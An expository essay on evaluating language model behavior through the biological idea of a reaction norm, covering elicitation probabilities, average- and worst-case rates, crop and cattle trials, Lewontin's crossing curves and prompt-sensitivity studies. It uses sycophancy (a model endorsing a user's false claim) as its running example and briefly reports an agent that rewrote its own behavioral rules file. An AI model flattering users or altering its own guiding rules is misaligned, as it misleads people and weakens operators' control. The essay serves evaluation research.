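# Sampling contexts to estimate a language model's reaction norm

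## Reaction norms and the behavior of language models

In biology, a reaction norm is the function that maps each environment to the phenotype a given genotype produces there. The genotype is an organism's hereditary makeup, and the phenotype is its observable traits, including its shape, physiology, and behavior. A reaction norm describes a genotype's phenotypic plasticity, which is its capacity to produce different phenotypes in different environments. The steeper the norm, the more the trait changes with the environment, and a flat norm means that the trait doesn't change at all.

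A language model can be described in a similar way. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, but the same weights can produce quite different behavior for different inputs. A model may correct a user's mistake in one conversation and go along with the same mistake in another. A full account of its behavior would therefore be a function over inputs rather than a single score, and anyone who wants to learn that function can test only a small fraction of them. "Reaction norm" is not a standard term among people who evaluate language models, but they face a similar problem under other names, and biologists have been working on a version of it since 1909.

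### Woltereck's water fleas

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen drew the distinction between genotype and phenotype in the early twentieth century. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* describes his view that the genotype gives rise to the phenotype through development, under the influence of the environment. Johannsen worked with "pure lines" of barley and beans, each descended from one self-fertilized plant, so all members of a line shared a genotype.

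The zoologist Richard Woltereck applied the same design to *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans that reproduce asexually and quickly, which makes it easy to raise many animals of one genotype. As Peirson recounts in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, Woltereck wanted to undermine the view that evolution proceeds only in sudden leaps. He took lines from ecologically different ponds, raised them under different conditions, and noticed that traits such as head height responded to the conditions differently in each line. He plotted the trait against one environmental variable, for instance relative head height against food supply, and called such a graph a phenotype curve.

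One of his comparisons shows why the whole curve matters. He raised three local forms of one species at the same middling temperature on poor, medium and rich supplies of algae. On poor food, all three had nearly the same low, round head. On medium food, the first form grew a tall helmet, the second stayed low, and the third grew no helmet. On rich food, the first two were about equally tall, while the third rose only a little. An experimenter who had tried only the poor and rich diets would have found almost no difference between the first two forms, which differ plainly on medium food. The geneticist Richard Lewontin later built a general argument on the fact that such comparisons depend on the environments chosen.

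Woltereck thought that describing a single trait took many curves. For head height alone, he wanted a separate curve for each combination of generation (early, middle or late) and temperature (low, medium or high). That makes nine curves, and measuring each at three food levels requires 27 cultures of animals. Even these would leave out the gas and salt content of the water and all values between the chosen levels. His *Reaktionsnorm* was the totality of such relationships, and he expected that recording them all would take almost infinitely many curves.

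The term's meaning has since narrowed. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* (Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar, 2015) dates the habit of calling a single phenotype curve a reaction norm to the 1920s, though Woltereck had already allowed in 1909 that one curve could count as a "partial" reaction norm when an experimenter could manage no more. The paper also describes his original norm as covering the curves of the complete set of genotypes, which is broader than his own usage, since he assigned a norm to a given trait of a given line. Peirson notes that present-day biologists commonly use the term for changes in one trait over the range of environments that a particular study considers.

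The older, wider sense of "reaction norm" is the relevant one for language models, because the user's wording, the system's instructions and the preceding conversation jointly affect the output. Nobody has fully measured a reaction norm in this sense for any organism or model.

### From h(x) to r(c)

The modern notation is compact. Voelkl and Würbel (2021), in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, write $X$ for an environmental variable and $Y$ for a trait, and define the reaction norm $h$ by

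$$E(Y \mid x) = h(x).$$

The left side is the expected value of the trait when the environmental variable has the value $x$. Individual animals vary around that value because of measurement error and differences in other features of their surroundings. With two or more environmental variables, the curve becomes a surface or hypersurface. The mathematics allows any number of dimensions, but Voelkl and Würbel note that biologists rarely attempt high-dimensional norms because the data are cumbersome to collect and the result is hard to picture.

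In the counterpart for language models, the weights take the place of the genotype, the context takes the place of the environment, and behavior takes the place of the phenotype. Context here means everything the model receives before it produces an output: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the conversation so far, any documents, the results of any tools the model has used, and its own earlier steps. Fix the weights, and fix a behavior $B$ together with a rule for deciding whether an output shows it. The elicitation probability of the behavior in context $c$ is then

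$$r(c) = \Pr(\text{output shows } B \mid c).$$

This is a special case of the biologist's formula. Let $Y$ equal 1 when the output shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $Y$ is the probability that it equals 1, so $E(Y \mid c) = r(c)$.

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the context and on the tokens already drawn. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and $r(c)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that show the behavior. There are too many possible outputs to compute this sum, so a tester draws $n$ outputs from the same context, counts the number $k$ that show the behavior, and estimates $r(c)$ as $k/n$. If the true value is 0.10, 100 independent draws give an estimate with a standard error of 0.03.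 The settings that control how randomly the model draws its tokens also affect $r(c)$, so a tester has to hold them constant along with the weights.

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) made this comparison earlier, for a different purpose. Its example is *Daphnia*, the animal Woltereck studied. *Daphnia* of the same genotype grow a protective helmet and a tail spine if they detect chemicals that predators release, but not otherwise. The output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, likewise depends on both its fixed weights and its prompt. The paper treats in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as a form of plasticity, and the slow adjustment of weights in training as the analogue of evolution.

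Ku and colleagues tested the idea on small four-layer transformers with two tasks: predicting values of a sine wave from ten examples, and assigning labels to handwritten characters. During training they varied how stable the task was over time and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. They then gave the networks prompts whose examples contradicted the current training task, to see whether the networks relied on the prompt or on their weights. Evolutionary theory predicts plasticity in changeable environments with reliable cues, and loss of plasticity in stable ones. The networks mostly behaved accordingly, but in the character task, when the labels in the prompt were perfectly accurate, they kept relying on the prompt even if the task never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping this plasticity may have almost no disadvantage for a transformer, or that relying on the weights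 was too hard to learn.

These experiments are decent evidence that comparing weights to a genotype and a prompt to an environment can yield correct predictions. But they are about how training makes small networks sensitive to context, and they do not estimate $r(c)$ for a deployed language model.

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), a single-author preprint, is a weaker precedent. It compares weights to DNA and groups instructions, surroundings and hardware into "shells" around them. Jeong cites 24,923 decisions by 720 agents to support the claim that behavior varies systematically with the shells, but describes much of the larger medical framework as conceptual or not yet validated.

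### The average-case rate and the worst-case value

One simple behavior is agreeing with a user's false claim. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia (it is Canberra). The model shows the behavior if its reply endorses the claim. The table gives three contexts in which this might happen, with illustrative numbers rather than measurements. The last two columns show how often each context might occur in two products built on the same model.

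| Context | $r(c)$ | Share in a homework helper | Share in a companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the claim and asks the model to check it | 0.01 | 90% | 20% |
| The user makes the claim and mentions twenty years of teaching geography | 0.10 | 9% | 30% |
| The user makes the claim, and the system prompt forbids contradicting users | 0.60 | 1% | 50% |

A context distribution $D$ is a stated rule for how often each context occurs. The average-case rate is the mean of $r(c)$ over that distribution:

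$$R(D) = \sum_{c} D(c)\, r(c).$$

For the homework helper this comes to 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.006 = 0.024, or about one reply in forty. For the companion app it is 0.332, or about one in three. Both apps use the same weights and have the same values of $r(c)$, so the roughly fourteenfold difference comes entirely from $D$. Voelkl and Würbel make the same separation in biology, pairing the reaction norm with a probability density for the state of the environment and deriving the spread of expected trait values from both.

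The worst-case value drops the frequencies and keeps only a set of contexts $S$:

$$W(S) = \sup_{c \in S} r(c).$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no $r(c)$ in the set exceeds. For a finite set, it is the largest value. Over all three contexts in the table, the worst-case value $W(S)$ is 0.60. If the model's provider could guarantee that no system prompt forbids contradiction, $S$ would no longer include the last context and $W(S)$ would fall to 0.10, again with no change to the model.

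Neither number can be interpreted unless $D$ or $S$ is specified. "The model agrees with false claims 2.4% of the time" describes a model and a population of conversations, and it can be true of one product and badly wrong for another. "The model's worst case is 60%" has the same problem less obviously, because it seems to cover every possible input. If $S$ also includes contexts in which the user asks the model to play a character who believes that Sydney is the capital, the worst-case value may approach 1, and a model that simply follows the rules of a game gets the same number as one that misleads people. Whoever sets $S$ has to decide whether to include such contexts, and that decision can change the result more than switching models would.

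### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The analogy is strongest in its structure. In both cases something fixed responds differently to different surroundings, so a ranking made in one environment may not hold in another. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* explains that the boldest animal stays the boldest in every environment if the animals' behavioral reaction norms are parallel, but that the ranking can change if they are not. The ranking of two language models can change in the same way. If one model agrees with false claims less often than the other in plain questions but more often under social pressure, we can't say which is more sycophantic without specifying the contexts.

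Voelkl and Würbel note that a reaction norm has adaptive value only within a limited range, and that environments far outside those in a species' evolutionary past can provoke pathological responses. It seems reasonable to worry about contexts far from a model's training data for a similar reason. The biology does not establish that language models have this problem, but it may be a reason to test them in such contexts.

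Models are much easier to copy than animals, because a model file can be copied exactly. Woltereck needed asexual animals to hold the genotype constant, and even genetically identical animals reach an experiment with different histories, because the environment acts on them throughout development. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which treats weights as a genome that a program passes on to its offspring, has to make the program mutate the weights, since perfect copies would not evolve. A tester can also reset a model but not an animal. *Context-dependent trait covariances* calls for at least two measurements of each trait in each environment to tell how relationships between behaviors shift, and an animal has lived through the first measurement by the time of the second. The tester can give a model the same context a thousand times with no trace of the earlier trials. Only people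 who have the model file get the full advantage, because someone who uses a model through a company's online service usually cannot verify that the weights are the same as last month.

In other respects, a model is harder to study than an organism. A feeding level stays roughly where the experimenter sets it, whereas a model's context changes during a run, partly through the model's own output. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, adds each step and each tool result to the context of the next step. Jeong describes an agent whose file of behavioral rules changed 14 times in 30 days while its weights stayed the same. The human operator made two of the changes and the agent made the other twelve, including deleting the phrase "eager to please" from its own description. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that the starting context may be a poor predictor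 of the contexts that a model meets later. Longer runs also give a behavior more chances to occur. If a behavior has an elicitation probability of 0.01 at each step, given that it has not occurred before, the chance that it occurs at least once in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

A language model's outputs can vary within one context, just as animals of one genotype vary within one environment, which is why the reaction norm gives an expected value. Much of the variation among animals comes from surroundings that the experimenter failed to control, and better control reduces it. But a model can give different answers to exactly the same context because its software draws tokens at random. One good answer therefore does not show that $r(c)$ is zero, even if the tester has fixed everything else.

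The analogy is weakest on the horizontal axis of the graph. Food supply and temperature are ordered quantities, so an experimenter who has measured a trait at 18 and 20 degrees can make a fair guess about 19. Contexts are texts, and no natural scale places one system prompt between two others. A biological model that Sara Via and Russell Lande proposed in 1985 may fit better. Peirson explains that it treats a reaction norm as a list of separate but correlated trait values, one for each environment, instead of a continuous function. Under that model, a result in one context supports a prediction about another only to the extent that the two values are correlated, and the correlation needs its own evidence. Unlike Woltereck's ponds, possible contexts are also far too numerous to list, and some come from people who are trying to make the language model fail.

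## How biologists choose environments, and where the choice misleads

Plant breeders work on a smaller version of this problem. A breeder can grow a new variety in perhaps nine fields but wants to know how it will do in future seasons on all the farms that may plant it. Over the past sixty years or so, breeders have developed methods for choosing test fields and fitting reaction norms to the results. These methods often work, but a poor choice of environments sometimes produces a badly wrong answer.

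### Joint regression

To draw one curve per genotype, a breeder needs a single number for each field on the horizontal axis, but fields differ in rainfall, soil, temperature, day length and much else. In 1963 Finlay and Wilkinson proposed rating each field by the average performance of the genotypes grown there. A field where most genotypes do well counts as a good environment, whatever the reason. Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk (2013), in *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data*, call this method regression on the mean; it is also known as joint regression.

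The table shows an invented trial of three genotypes in three fields, with yields in tonnes per hectare.

| | Dry field | Middling field | Wet field | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Genotype B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Genotype C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean of all three | 3 | 5 | 7 | | |
| Score of the field | −2 | 0 | +2 | | |

The breeder first averages the yields in each field, which gives 3, 5 and 7, and then subtracts the overall average of 5 to get the scores. The next step is to fit a straight line for each genotype $i$ across the environments $j$:

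$$Y_{ij} = \mu_i + \beta_i I_j + \delta_{ij}.$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the yield of genotype $i$ in environment $j$, $I_j$ is the environment's score, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the yield's deviation from the line. The intercept $\mu_i$ is the expected yield in an average environment. The slope $\beta_i$ is the expected change in yield when the score rises by one. If every genotype grows in every field, the slopes average 1 by construction, so a slope above 1 means the genotype is more sensitive than average. Genotype C has a slope of 0, which makes it the best choice for the dry field and the worst for the wet one.

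These numbers describe a genotype only in relation to the rest of the trial. If the breeder leaves out genotype A, the field averages become 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and B's slope doubles from 1 to 2 although its yields haven't changed. Malosetti and colleagues note that dropping a few environments also changes the estimated effect of each genotype. If only strong varieties grow in one field, its high average will make the field look better than it is. For trials where some varieties are missing from some fields, *FW*, an article about software for this regression, recommends estimating the genotype and environment effects together instead of taking raw averages.

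A straight line may also miss a lot. Malosetti and colleagues fitted the model to 211 maize families in eight environments with different levels of drought and nitrogen stress. After they removed the average differences between families and between environments, a sum of squares of 813 remained. Differences in slope accounted for 230, or 28%. The other 583 combines experimental error and responses that do not follow the line. *Genetic basis of phenotypic plasticity and genotype × environment interactions*, a study of tomatoes, uses the variance around the line to measure nonlinear plasticity.

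To do the same calculation for language models, a tester could score each context by the average elicitation probability across a panel of models, then regress each model's own probabilities on that score. The result would have the same limitation, because each model's slope would depend on which other models were in the panel.

### How many environments, and how far apart

*Environmental context of phenotypic plasticity in flowering time in sorghum and rice* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the estimated slopes depend on the environments in the trial. The data covered 237 sorghum lines from a single cross, grown in nine combinations of site and year in Iowa, Kansas and Puerto Rico, and 174 rice lines grown in nine environments at six sites. The trait was flowering time. The rice population took an average of 63 days to flower in one environment and 120 in another.

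For each crop, Guo and colleagues took all 501 subsets of two to eight environments. They estimated each line's intercept and slope from each subset and correlated these estimates with those from all nine environments. For the worst sorghum pair, Puerto Rico in 2012 and Iowa in 2014, the correlation for slopes was −0.56, so the lines that looked most responsive in that pair tended to be less responsive overall. For the worst rice pair, it was −0.18. When a subset covers only a small range of average flowering times, local peculiarities of the fields can outweigh the main environmental trend.

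Spacing the environments more widely fixed most of this. Once a subset covered 38% of the full range of environmental means in sorghum, or 39% in rice, the correlations for both slope and intercept reached 0.80 or higher. Adding environments also helped, and subsets of four or more generally gave high correlations for the slopes. The intercepts were consistently less sensitive to the choice of environments, as one would expect, since a few similar fields can show roughly how early a line flowers without showing how its flowering time changes.

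Guo and colleagues also used DNA markers to predict the slopes of lines they had left out of the estimation. In sorghum, the lowest correlation between these predictions and the full-trial slopes was −0.37 with the fewest environments, and it rose to 0.75 as the number of environments increased. A bad choice of environments therefore affects predictions for new genotypes as well as tested ones.

The most striking result concerns the two most extreme environments. In sorghum these were Puerto Rico in 2012, where the plants flowered earliest, and Kansas in 2012, where they flowered latest. This single pair gave slopes that correlated at 0.98 with those from all nine environments, and intercepts that correlated at 0.94. The rice figures were 0.99 and 0.98. It would be convenient if two well-chosen environments could generally replace nine, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The two extremes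 are among the nine, and they also have a large influence on the nine-environment slopes. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat\beta_i = \frac{\sum_j I_j Y_{ij}}{\sum_j I_j^2},$$

so the weight of an environment grows with its distance from the average. Some agreement was built in.

Guo and colleagues also state that the result depends on a linear reaction norm. Two points are enough to fit a straight line, but not to detect a bend between them, such as those in Woltereck's curves. Laitinen (2024) notes in *Importance of phenotypic plasticity in crop resilience*, a commentary on the sorghum and rice study, that nonlinear responses are more common than linear ones for agricultural traits, and that the best and worst performance need not occur at the extremes of the range. An elicitation probability also can't follow a sloping line indefinitely, because it has to stay between 0 and 1.

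The error from assuming the wrong shape for a reaction norm depends on its true shape. De Villemereuil and Chevin, in *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*, simulated two curved reaction norms and fitted a quadratic to each. The quadratic captured 89% of the variance due to plasticity for an S-shaped curve, but only 65% for a thermal performance curve, which rises slowly to an optimum and then drops steeply. Estimating a separate value for each environment recovered the total variance due to plasticity without bias in both cases. Because this approach assumes no shape, it gives no predictions for environments between those sampled.

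### Replacing the mean score with a physiological index

Another practical drawback of the mean score is that a breeder can compute it only after growing the plants. Guo and colleagues therefore also use an environmental index, a number calculated from field conditions before the trait appears. To find one, researchers compute weather variables over different windows of the growing season and look for a combination that closely tracks the environmental means and makes biological sense. For sorghum, researchers had earlier chosen photothermal time, which combines temperature and day length, between days 18 and 43 after planting. For rice, they had chosen growing degree days, a running total of warmth above a base temperature, between days 9 and 50.

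The index then takes the place of $I_j$ in the regression. A breeder can calculate it before the plants flower, even for a field that was never in the trial, and read each line's expected flowering time off its reaction norm. This makes the index more useful than a score that exists only for past trials, but, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, it has to remain relevant in the new environments. The original trial cannot establish that it will. A search through many variables and windows, with only nine environments to fit, may find a good match by chance, and even a real relationship may fail elsewhere if a different variable or growth stage becomes important.

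Drouault, Palaffre and colleagues (2025), in *A reaction norm for flowering time plasticity reveals physiological footprints*, go further and build the norm from what physiologists know about maize. They object that the mean score defines the environment only abstractly and often mixes several causes together. Their own horizontal axis is the day length $x$ at the stage when the plant becomes sensitive to it, and flowering time $T$, measured in accumulated warmth, follows a bent line:

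$$T(x) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } x \le b,\\ a + c\,(x-b) & \text{if } x > b. \end{cases}$$

The parameter $a$ is the genotype's basic flowering time, $b$ is the critical day length, and $c$ is the genotype's sensitivity to longer days. *Characterization of adaptation mechanisms in sorghum* describes the same kind of threshold, so a crop can respond linearly to a mean score even if its response to one of the underlying variables bends sharply.

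The maize work also shows that two genotypes in the same field can experience different environments. Fast-developing plants reach the sensitive stage earlier in the year than slow ones, when the days are a different length. Drouault and colleagues found that, at high latitudes, genotypes in the same field experienced day lengths that differed by up to several hours. Two language model agents that start from an identical task also experience different environments once they take different steps.

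### Lewontin's crossing curves

After choosing a good axis, the experimenter still has to decide which part of it to sample. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argued that conclusions about genes and environments can depend entirely on this choice. He was attacking an inference prominent in debates about IQ at the time, that if a trait is highly heritable, changing the environment would have little effect on it.

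The statistical method in question was the analysis of variance. It divides an individual's deviation from the population average into parts:

$$Y - \mu = (G-\mu) + (E-\mu) + GE + e.$$

Here $Y$ is the individual's trait value and $\mu$ is the population mean. $G$ is the mean for everyone with the same genotype, averaged over the environments they live in, and $E$ is the mean for everyone in the same environment. $GE$ is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of genotype and environment, and $e$ is the remainder. Since $G$ is an average over environments, it changes when some environments become more common, even if no genotype's reaction norm has changed.

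One of Lewontin's diagrams shows two reaction norms that both rise with temperature and cross in the middle. With invented numbers, one genotype's trait value might rise from 40 at 10 degrees to 60 at 30 degrees, while the other's rises from 20 to 80, so that both are 50 at 20 degrees. If all temperatures in this range are equally common, the genotypes have the same average, and the difference between them is entirely interaction. But if almost all individuals live at 10 to 12 degrees, the first genotype is ahead by 16 to 20 points there. An analysis of variance would then show a strong genotype effect and little interaction, and a reader might conclude that the first genotype is better at every temperature, even though it is 20 points behind at 30 degrees.

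Collecting more data from the same cold places would only make the misleading answer more precise. Lewontin argued that this problem differs from ordinary sampling error, because the environments a population currently occupies result from its history and were not sampled from the possible environments to represent the full reaction norm. For this reason, he called the analysis of variance a local analysis. In the notation for language models, the analysis describes the combined effect of $r(c)$ and one distribution $D$, and it can't separate the two.

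Holding the environment constant doesn't solve the problem, because it can shrink or enlarge the differences depending on which environment the experimenter picks. In the example above, the two genotypes look nearly identical if temperatures cluster around 20 degrees. Moving every organism to exactly 30 degrees removes all environmental variation but increases the total variance, because the genotypes differ by 20 points there.

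De Villemereuil and Chevin give a more recent example, in which two distributions with the same mean and variance lead to different descriptions of one curve. The curve is equivalent in shape to $y = x + x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The straight part contributes a variance of $V(x) = 1$, and the curved part contributes $V(x^2)$. If $x$ has a normal distribution, $V(x^2)$ is 2, so the slope accounts for 33% of the variation. If $x$ has a uniform distribution, $V(x^2)$ is only 0.8, and the slope accounts for 56%. The curve looks mostly linear in the second analysis because all the uniform distribution's values lie within about 1.7 of the mean, while the normal distribution includes some extreme values, where the squared term dominates.

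Lewontin also discusses canalization, in which development produces nearly the same phenotype despite differences in genes or surroundings. In his account, this buffering works in the environments that have been most common in the species' history. Outside them, different genotypes produce different phenotypes, and the trait becomes sensitive to the environment. So a flat reaction norm in ordinary conditions is poor evidence of stability in unusual ones. Whether training buffers language models in a similar way is an empirical question, but a tester who sees two models behave identically on familiar prompts should not assume they will match elsewhere.

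In 1974 Lewontin had little data on how often reaction norms cross. His main animal example was an experiment by Dobzhansky and Spassky on the survival of *Drosophila* larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most varied, and many of their curves crossed, so crossing does occur in practice. Parallel norms would avoid the problem, but a trial over a narrow range can't establish that the norms are parallel. Lewontin points out that such trials usually show little interaction even when there is a lot of it over the full range.

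### Target populations and typical herds

A breeder can answer part of this objection by stating in advance which environments matter. In crop research, the target population of environments is the range of places, seasons and growing conditions for which a breeder is selecting varieties. Malosetti and colleagues describe trials at many locations over several years as an attempt to expose the plants to stresses representative of future growing conditions. The target population, with a frequency for each environment, plays the same role as the context distribution $D$. If the target is right, a local average is what the breeder wants. Guo and colleagues note that climate change may make the old test sites unrepresentative, so breeders need to revisit the choice periodically.

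A sample that represents the target well may still be a bad one for estimating slopes. Guo and colleagues simulated 1,428 sorghum environments by combining their three locations with different years and planting dates, and calculated the photothermal index for each. The two real Kansas trials were unusual for that site, and without them the study would have covered a much narrower range. Sampling only typical seasons would have represented Kansas more fairly but given worse estimates of how sorghum responds to its environment. For studies of plasticity, they recommend sites where conditions vary a lot, such as Iowa and Kansas, over more uniform ones such as Puerto Rico.

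Dairy cattle provide a larger comparison between typical and varied samples. In *Modelling and estimation of genotype by environment interactions for production traits*, Huquet, Leclerc and Ducrocq (2012) asked whether the best cows for one kind of French farm were also the best for another. They described the environment of 15,756 herds, using 21 numbers per herd to summarize how management affected milk yield, fat content and protein content over the year. Many of these numbers were correlated, so the researchers combined them into 10 components, which kept 76% of the variance. The first component separated herds managed for a large volume of milk from those managed for a high fat content. The second measured how intensive production was. When the researchers fitted reaction norms to these components, the best models used only the first one or two.

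They then selected a typical set of 1,690 herds, close to the centers of three clusters, and a varied set of 539. For the varied set, they divided a map of the first two components into 25 equal cells and drew herds at random from each, which gave unusual farms a better chance of selection. They compared environments by their genetic correlation, which is 1 when the same genetic differences matter in both. For milk yield in the Holstein breed, the lowest correlation between any two environments was 0.96 in the typical set and 0.68 in the varied set. For fat yield, the figures were 0.97 and 0.60. The varied set therefore showed an interaction that was barely visible in the typical set, even though it had fewer herds.

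Huquet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that farmers in France don't need different cows for different farms. This seems right for their purpose, since the average correlation was at least 0.96 even in the varied set, and the low values involved only extreme environments. The 0.60 matters more to someone worried about how cattle would do on a very unusual farm. The reduction to components also keeps the directions in which herds differ most, so it can miss a feature that rarely varies between herds but could have a large effect on milk when it does.

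### The standardization fallacy

Laboratory biologists have often tried to remove environmental variation. They keep animals of one inbred strain in identical cages, at one temperature, on one diet. This makes the results less variable, so an experiment needs fewer animals to detect an effect. But Voelkl and Würbel argue that such an experiment tests a very narrow part of one reaction norm. If a second laboratory has slightly different sound levels, microbes or staff, it tests another part, and the two laboratories may get different results even if neither made a mistake. Würbel used the term "standardization fallacy" for the attempt to improve reproducibility through ever stricter standardization.

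Voelkl and Würbel cite an experiment in which Crabbe and colleagues tested the same mouse strains in three laboratories with rigorously matched protocols, and the differences between strains still depended on the laboratory. They also mention that Bayer could fully replicate only 14 of 67 published findings, and Amgen only 6 of 53. The replication figures are weaker evidence for their argument, because low statistical power, selective publication and fraud can also make replications fail.

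If researchers knew the reaction norm $h$, they could correct for the difference. A replication in environment $x_2$ should differ from an original experiment in environment $x_1$ by $h(x_2) - h(x_1)$. As Voelkl and Würbel admit, researchers who already knew that much would hardly need the experiment. A more practical remedy is the random lab model, which Kafkafi and colleagues proposed. It widens the standard error of the difference between a treatment group and a control group:

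$$SE = \sqrt{s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right) + 2s^2_{G\times E}}.$$

The first term is the usual one, where $s^2$ is the variance between animals and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. The second term allows for the interaction between genotype and laboratory. If $s^2$ is 100, $s^2_{G\times E}$ is 9 and each group has 10 animals, the standard error is about 6.2, compared with 4.5 under the usual formula. With 1,000 animals in each group, the usual formula gives 0.4, but the random lab model still gives 4.3. Testing more animals in the same laboratory can't reduce the second term, because it provides no information about other laboratories.

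This applies directly to language models. A tester who draws ten thousand outputs from one prompt learns $r(c)$ for that prompt very precisely, but learns almost nothing about how much $r(c)$ changes with the wording. A single experiment can't provide a value for the second term, and Voelkl and Würbel only hope that large databases will yield rough values for particular fields. The statistical model also works best when the remaining differences between laboratories are the sum of many small, independent effects, which together produce a roughly normal distribution. A single dominant factor with a nonlinear reaction norm can make the distribution non-normal.

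### Why biologists rarely vary many things at once

Measuring the whole reaction norm would avoid these problems, but the number of environments grows too quickly with the number of variables. Woltereck's 27 cultures covered only three variables at three levels each. Ten variables at three levels would need $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ cultures, before replication. The same multiplication applies to experiments that combine several features of a prompt. Even ten variables would omit most of the environment. Voelkl and Würbel remark that laboratories also standardize things nobody thinks to list, such as the absence of hailstorms and cats.

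Biologists manage with far fewer environments because they assume that a few variables dominate and that the norm is smooth, meaning that similar environments produce similar phenotypes. Temperature and day length account for much of the variation in when sorghum flowers, and one or two components were enough for the cattle. A quadratic surface in ten variables has only 66 coefficients (one constant, ten slopes, ten squared terms and 45 products of pairs), so if the norm is close to such a surface, about a hundred well-spaced environments could replace the 59,049. Smoothness can fail, as it does at the critical day length in maize. But day length is an ordered quantity, so an experimenter can find the threshold by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a short day that has no effect and a long day that does.

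Biologists can also usually assume that the environment doesn't adapt to exploit an organism's weaknesses. This is true of weather, but not of parasites or predators. None of these assumptions automatically holds for prompts. Before relying on a small set of contexts, a tester would need evidence that a few features account for most of the change in $r(c)$ and that small edits usually have small effects.

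## The space of contexts and what a finite number of tests can rule out

For language models, the lack of a good measure of similarity between contexts is a bigger obstacle than the number of contexts.

### How many contexts there are

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly two pages of English. Any token can occupy any position, so the number of possible contexts is

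$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}.$$

For comparison, the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, $10^{1{,}000}$ contexts would remain. An agent's context is often much longer than 1,000 tokens.

Surprisingly, this number doesn't matter at all for the average-case rate. To estimate $R(D)$, a tester draws a context from $D$, takes one output, and records whether it shows the behavior. The probability that it does is $\sum_c D(c)\,r(c)$, which is $R(D)$ itself. Each test is therefore like tossing a coin with the same bias, however many contexts $D$ covers. If $\hat R$ is the share of $n$ independent tests that show the behavior, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that

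$$\Pr\big(|\hat R - R(D)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For an error $t$ of two percentage points, the right side drops to 5% at about 4,600 tests. This number doesn't depend on how many contexts there are, just as the size of a country hardly affects how many people a pollster has to interview. But the tester must be able to draw contexts from $D$.

The worst-case value $W(S)$ is harder, because it can depend on a single context that almost never occurs. By finding a bad context, a tester can show that $W(S)$ is at least as high as the value found there. Showing that $W(S)$ is no higher requires a claim about contexts that nobody has tried. Suppose there were a distance $d$ between contexts and a constant $K$ such that

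$$|r(c) - r(c')| \le K\, d(c, c').$$

If every context in $S$ were within distance $\rho$ of a tested one, $W(S)$ could exceed the highest tested value by at most $K\rho$. The inequality formalizes the smoothness that biologists usually assume.

The simplest distance between two texts of the same length, the number of positions at which their tokens differ, is a poor guide to whether a model will treat them similarly. Changing "always" to "never" in an instruction replaces one token and may reverse the model's behavior, while two paraphrases can differ in nearly every token. Even under the far too generous assumption that replacing up to 100 of the 1,000 tokens never changes $r(c)$, each test would cover about $10^{640}$ contexts, and covering all contexts would take at least $10^{4{,}360}$ tests.

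A useful distance would have to track something closer to meaning and use far fewer dimensions. At a minimum, two wordings of the same request should be close together and produce similar behavior. Several research groups have tested whether the behavior is similar.

### How much rewording matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and the numbering of options. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. In one task, deleting the colons after two field labels raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. These cases are extreme, but across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points, still enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

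Sclar and colleagues also tested smoothness. They built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy moved in a single direction along the chain. Three unrelated numbers do so in two of their six possible orders, or 33.3% of the time. Accuracy did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. If each change had added or subtracted its own fixed amount, the share should have been about half, so the results look much more like what we would expect with no local structure. But each accuracy came from only 250 examples, and where the true differences were small, random error would also push the share toward a third.

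In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) gave five models 550 prompts that differed in mood, tense, voice, modal verb or choice of synonym. OPT 30b classified the sentiment of film reviews with 82% accuracy when the prompts used "may" and 66% when they used "might". Some of these prompts were odd English, such as "May you find this movie review positive?" After instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), changing the modal verb moved the same model's accuracy by less than one point on that dataset. But on another set of film reviews, switching from the present to the future tense raised the tuned model's accuracy from 90% to 96%.

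Leidinger and colleagues then tested whether these differences could be predicted from a prompt's length, word frequency, ambiguity or perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. None of these properties generally explained performance, and prompts that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. This suggests that it would be hard to place prompts along a simple axis.

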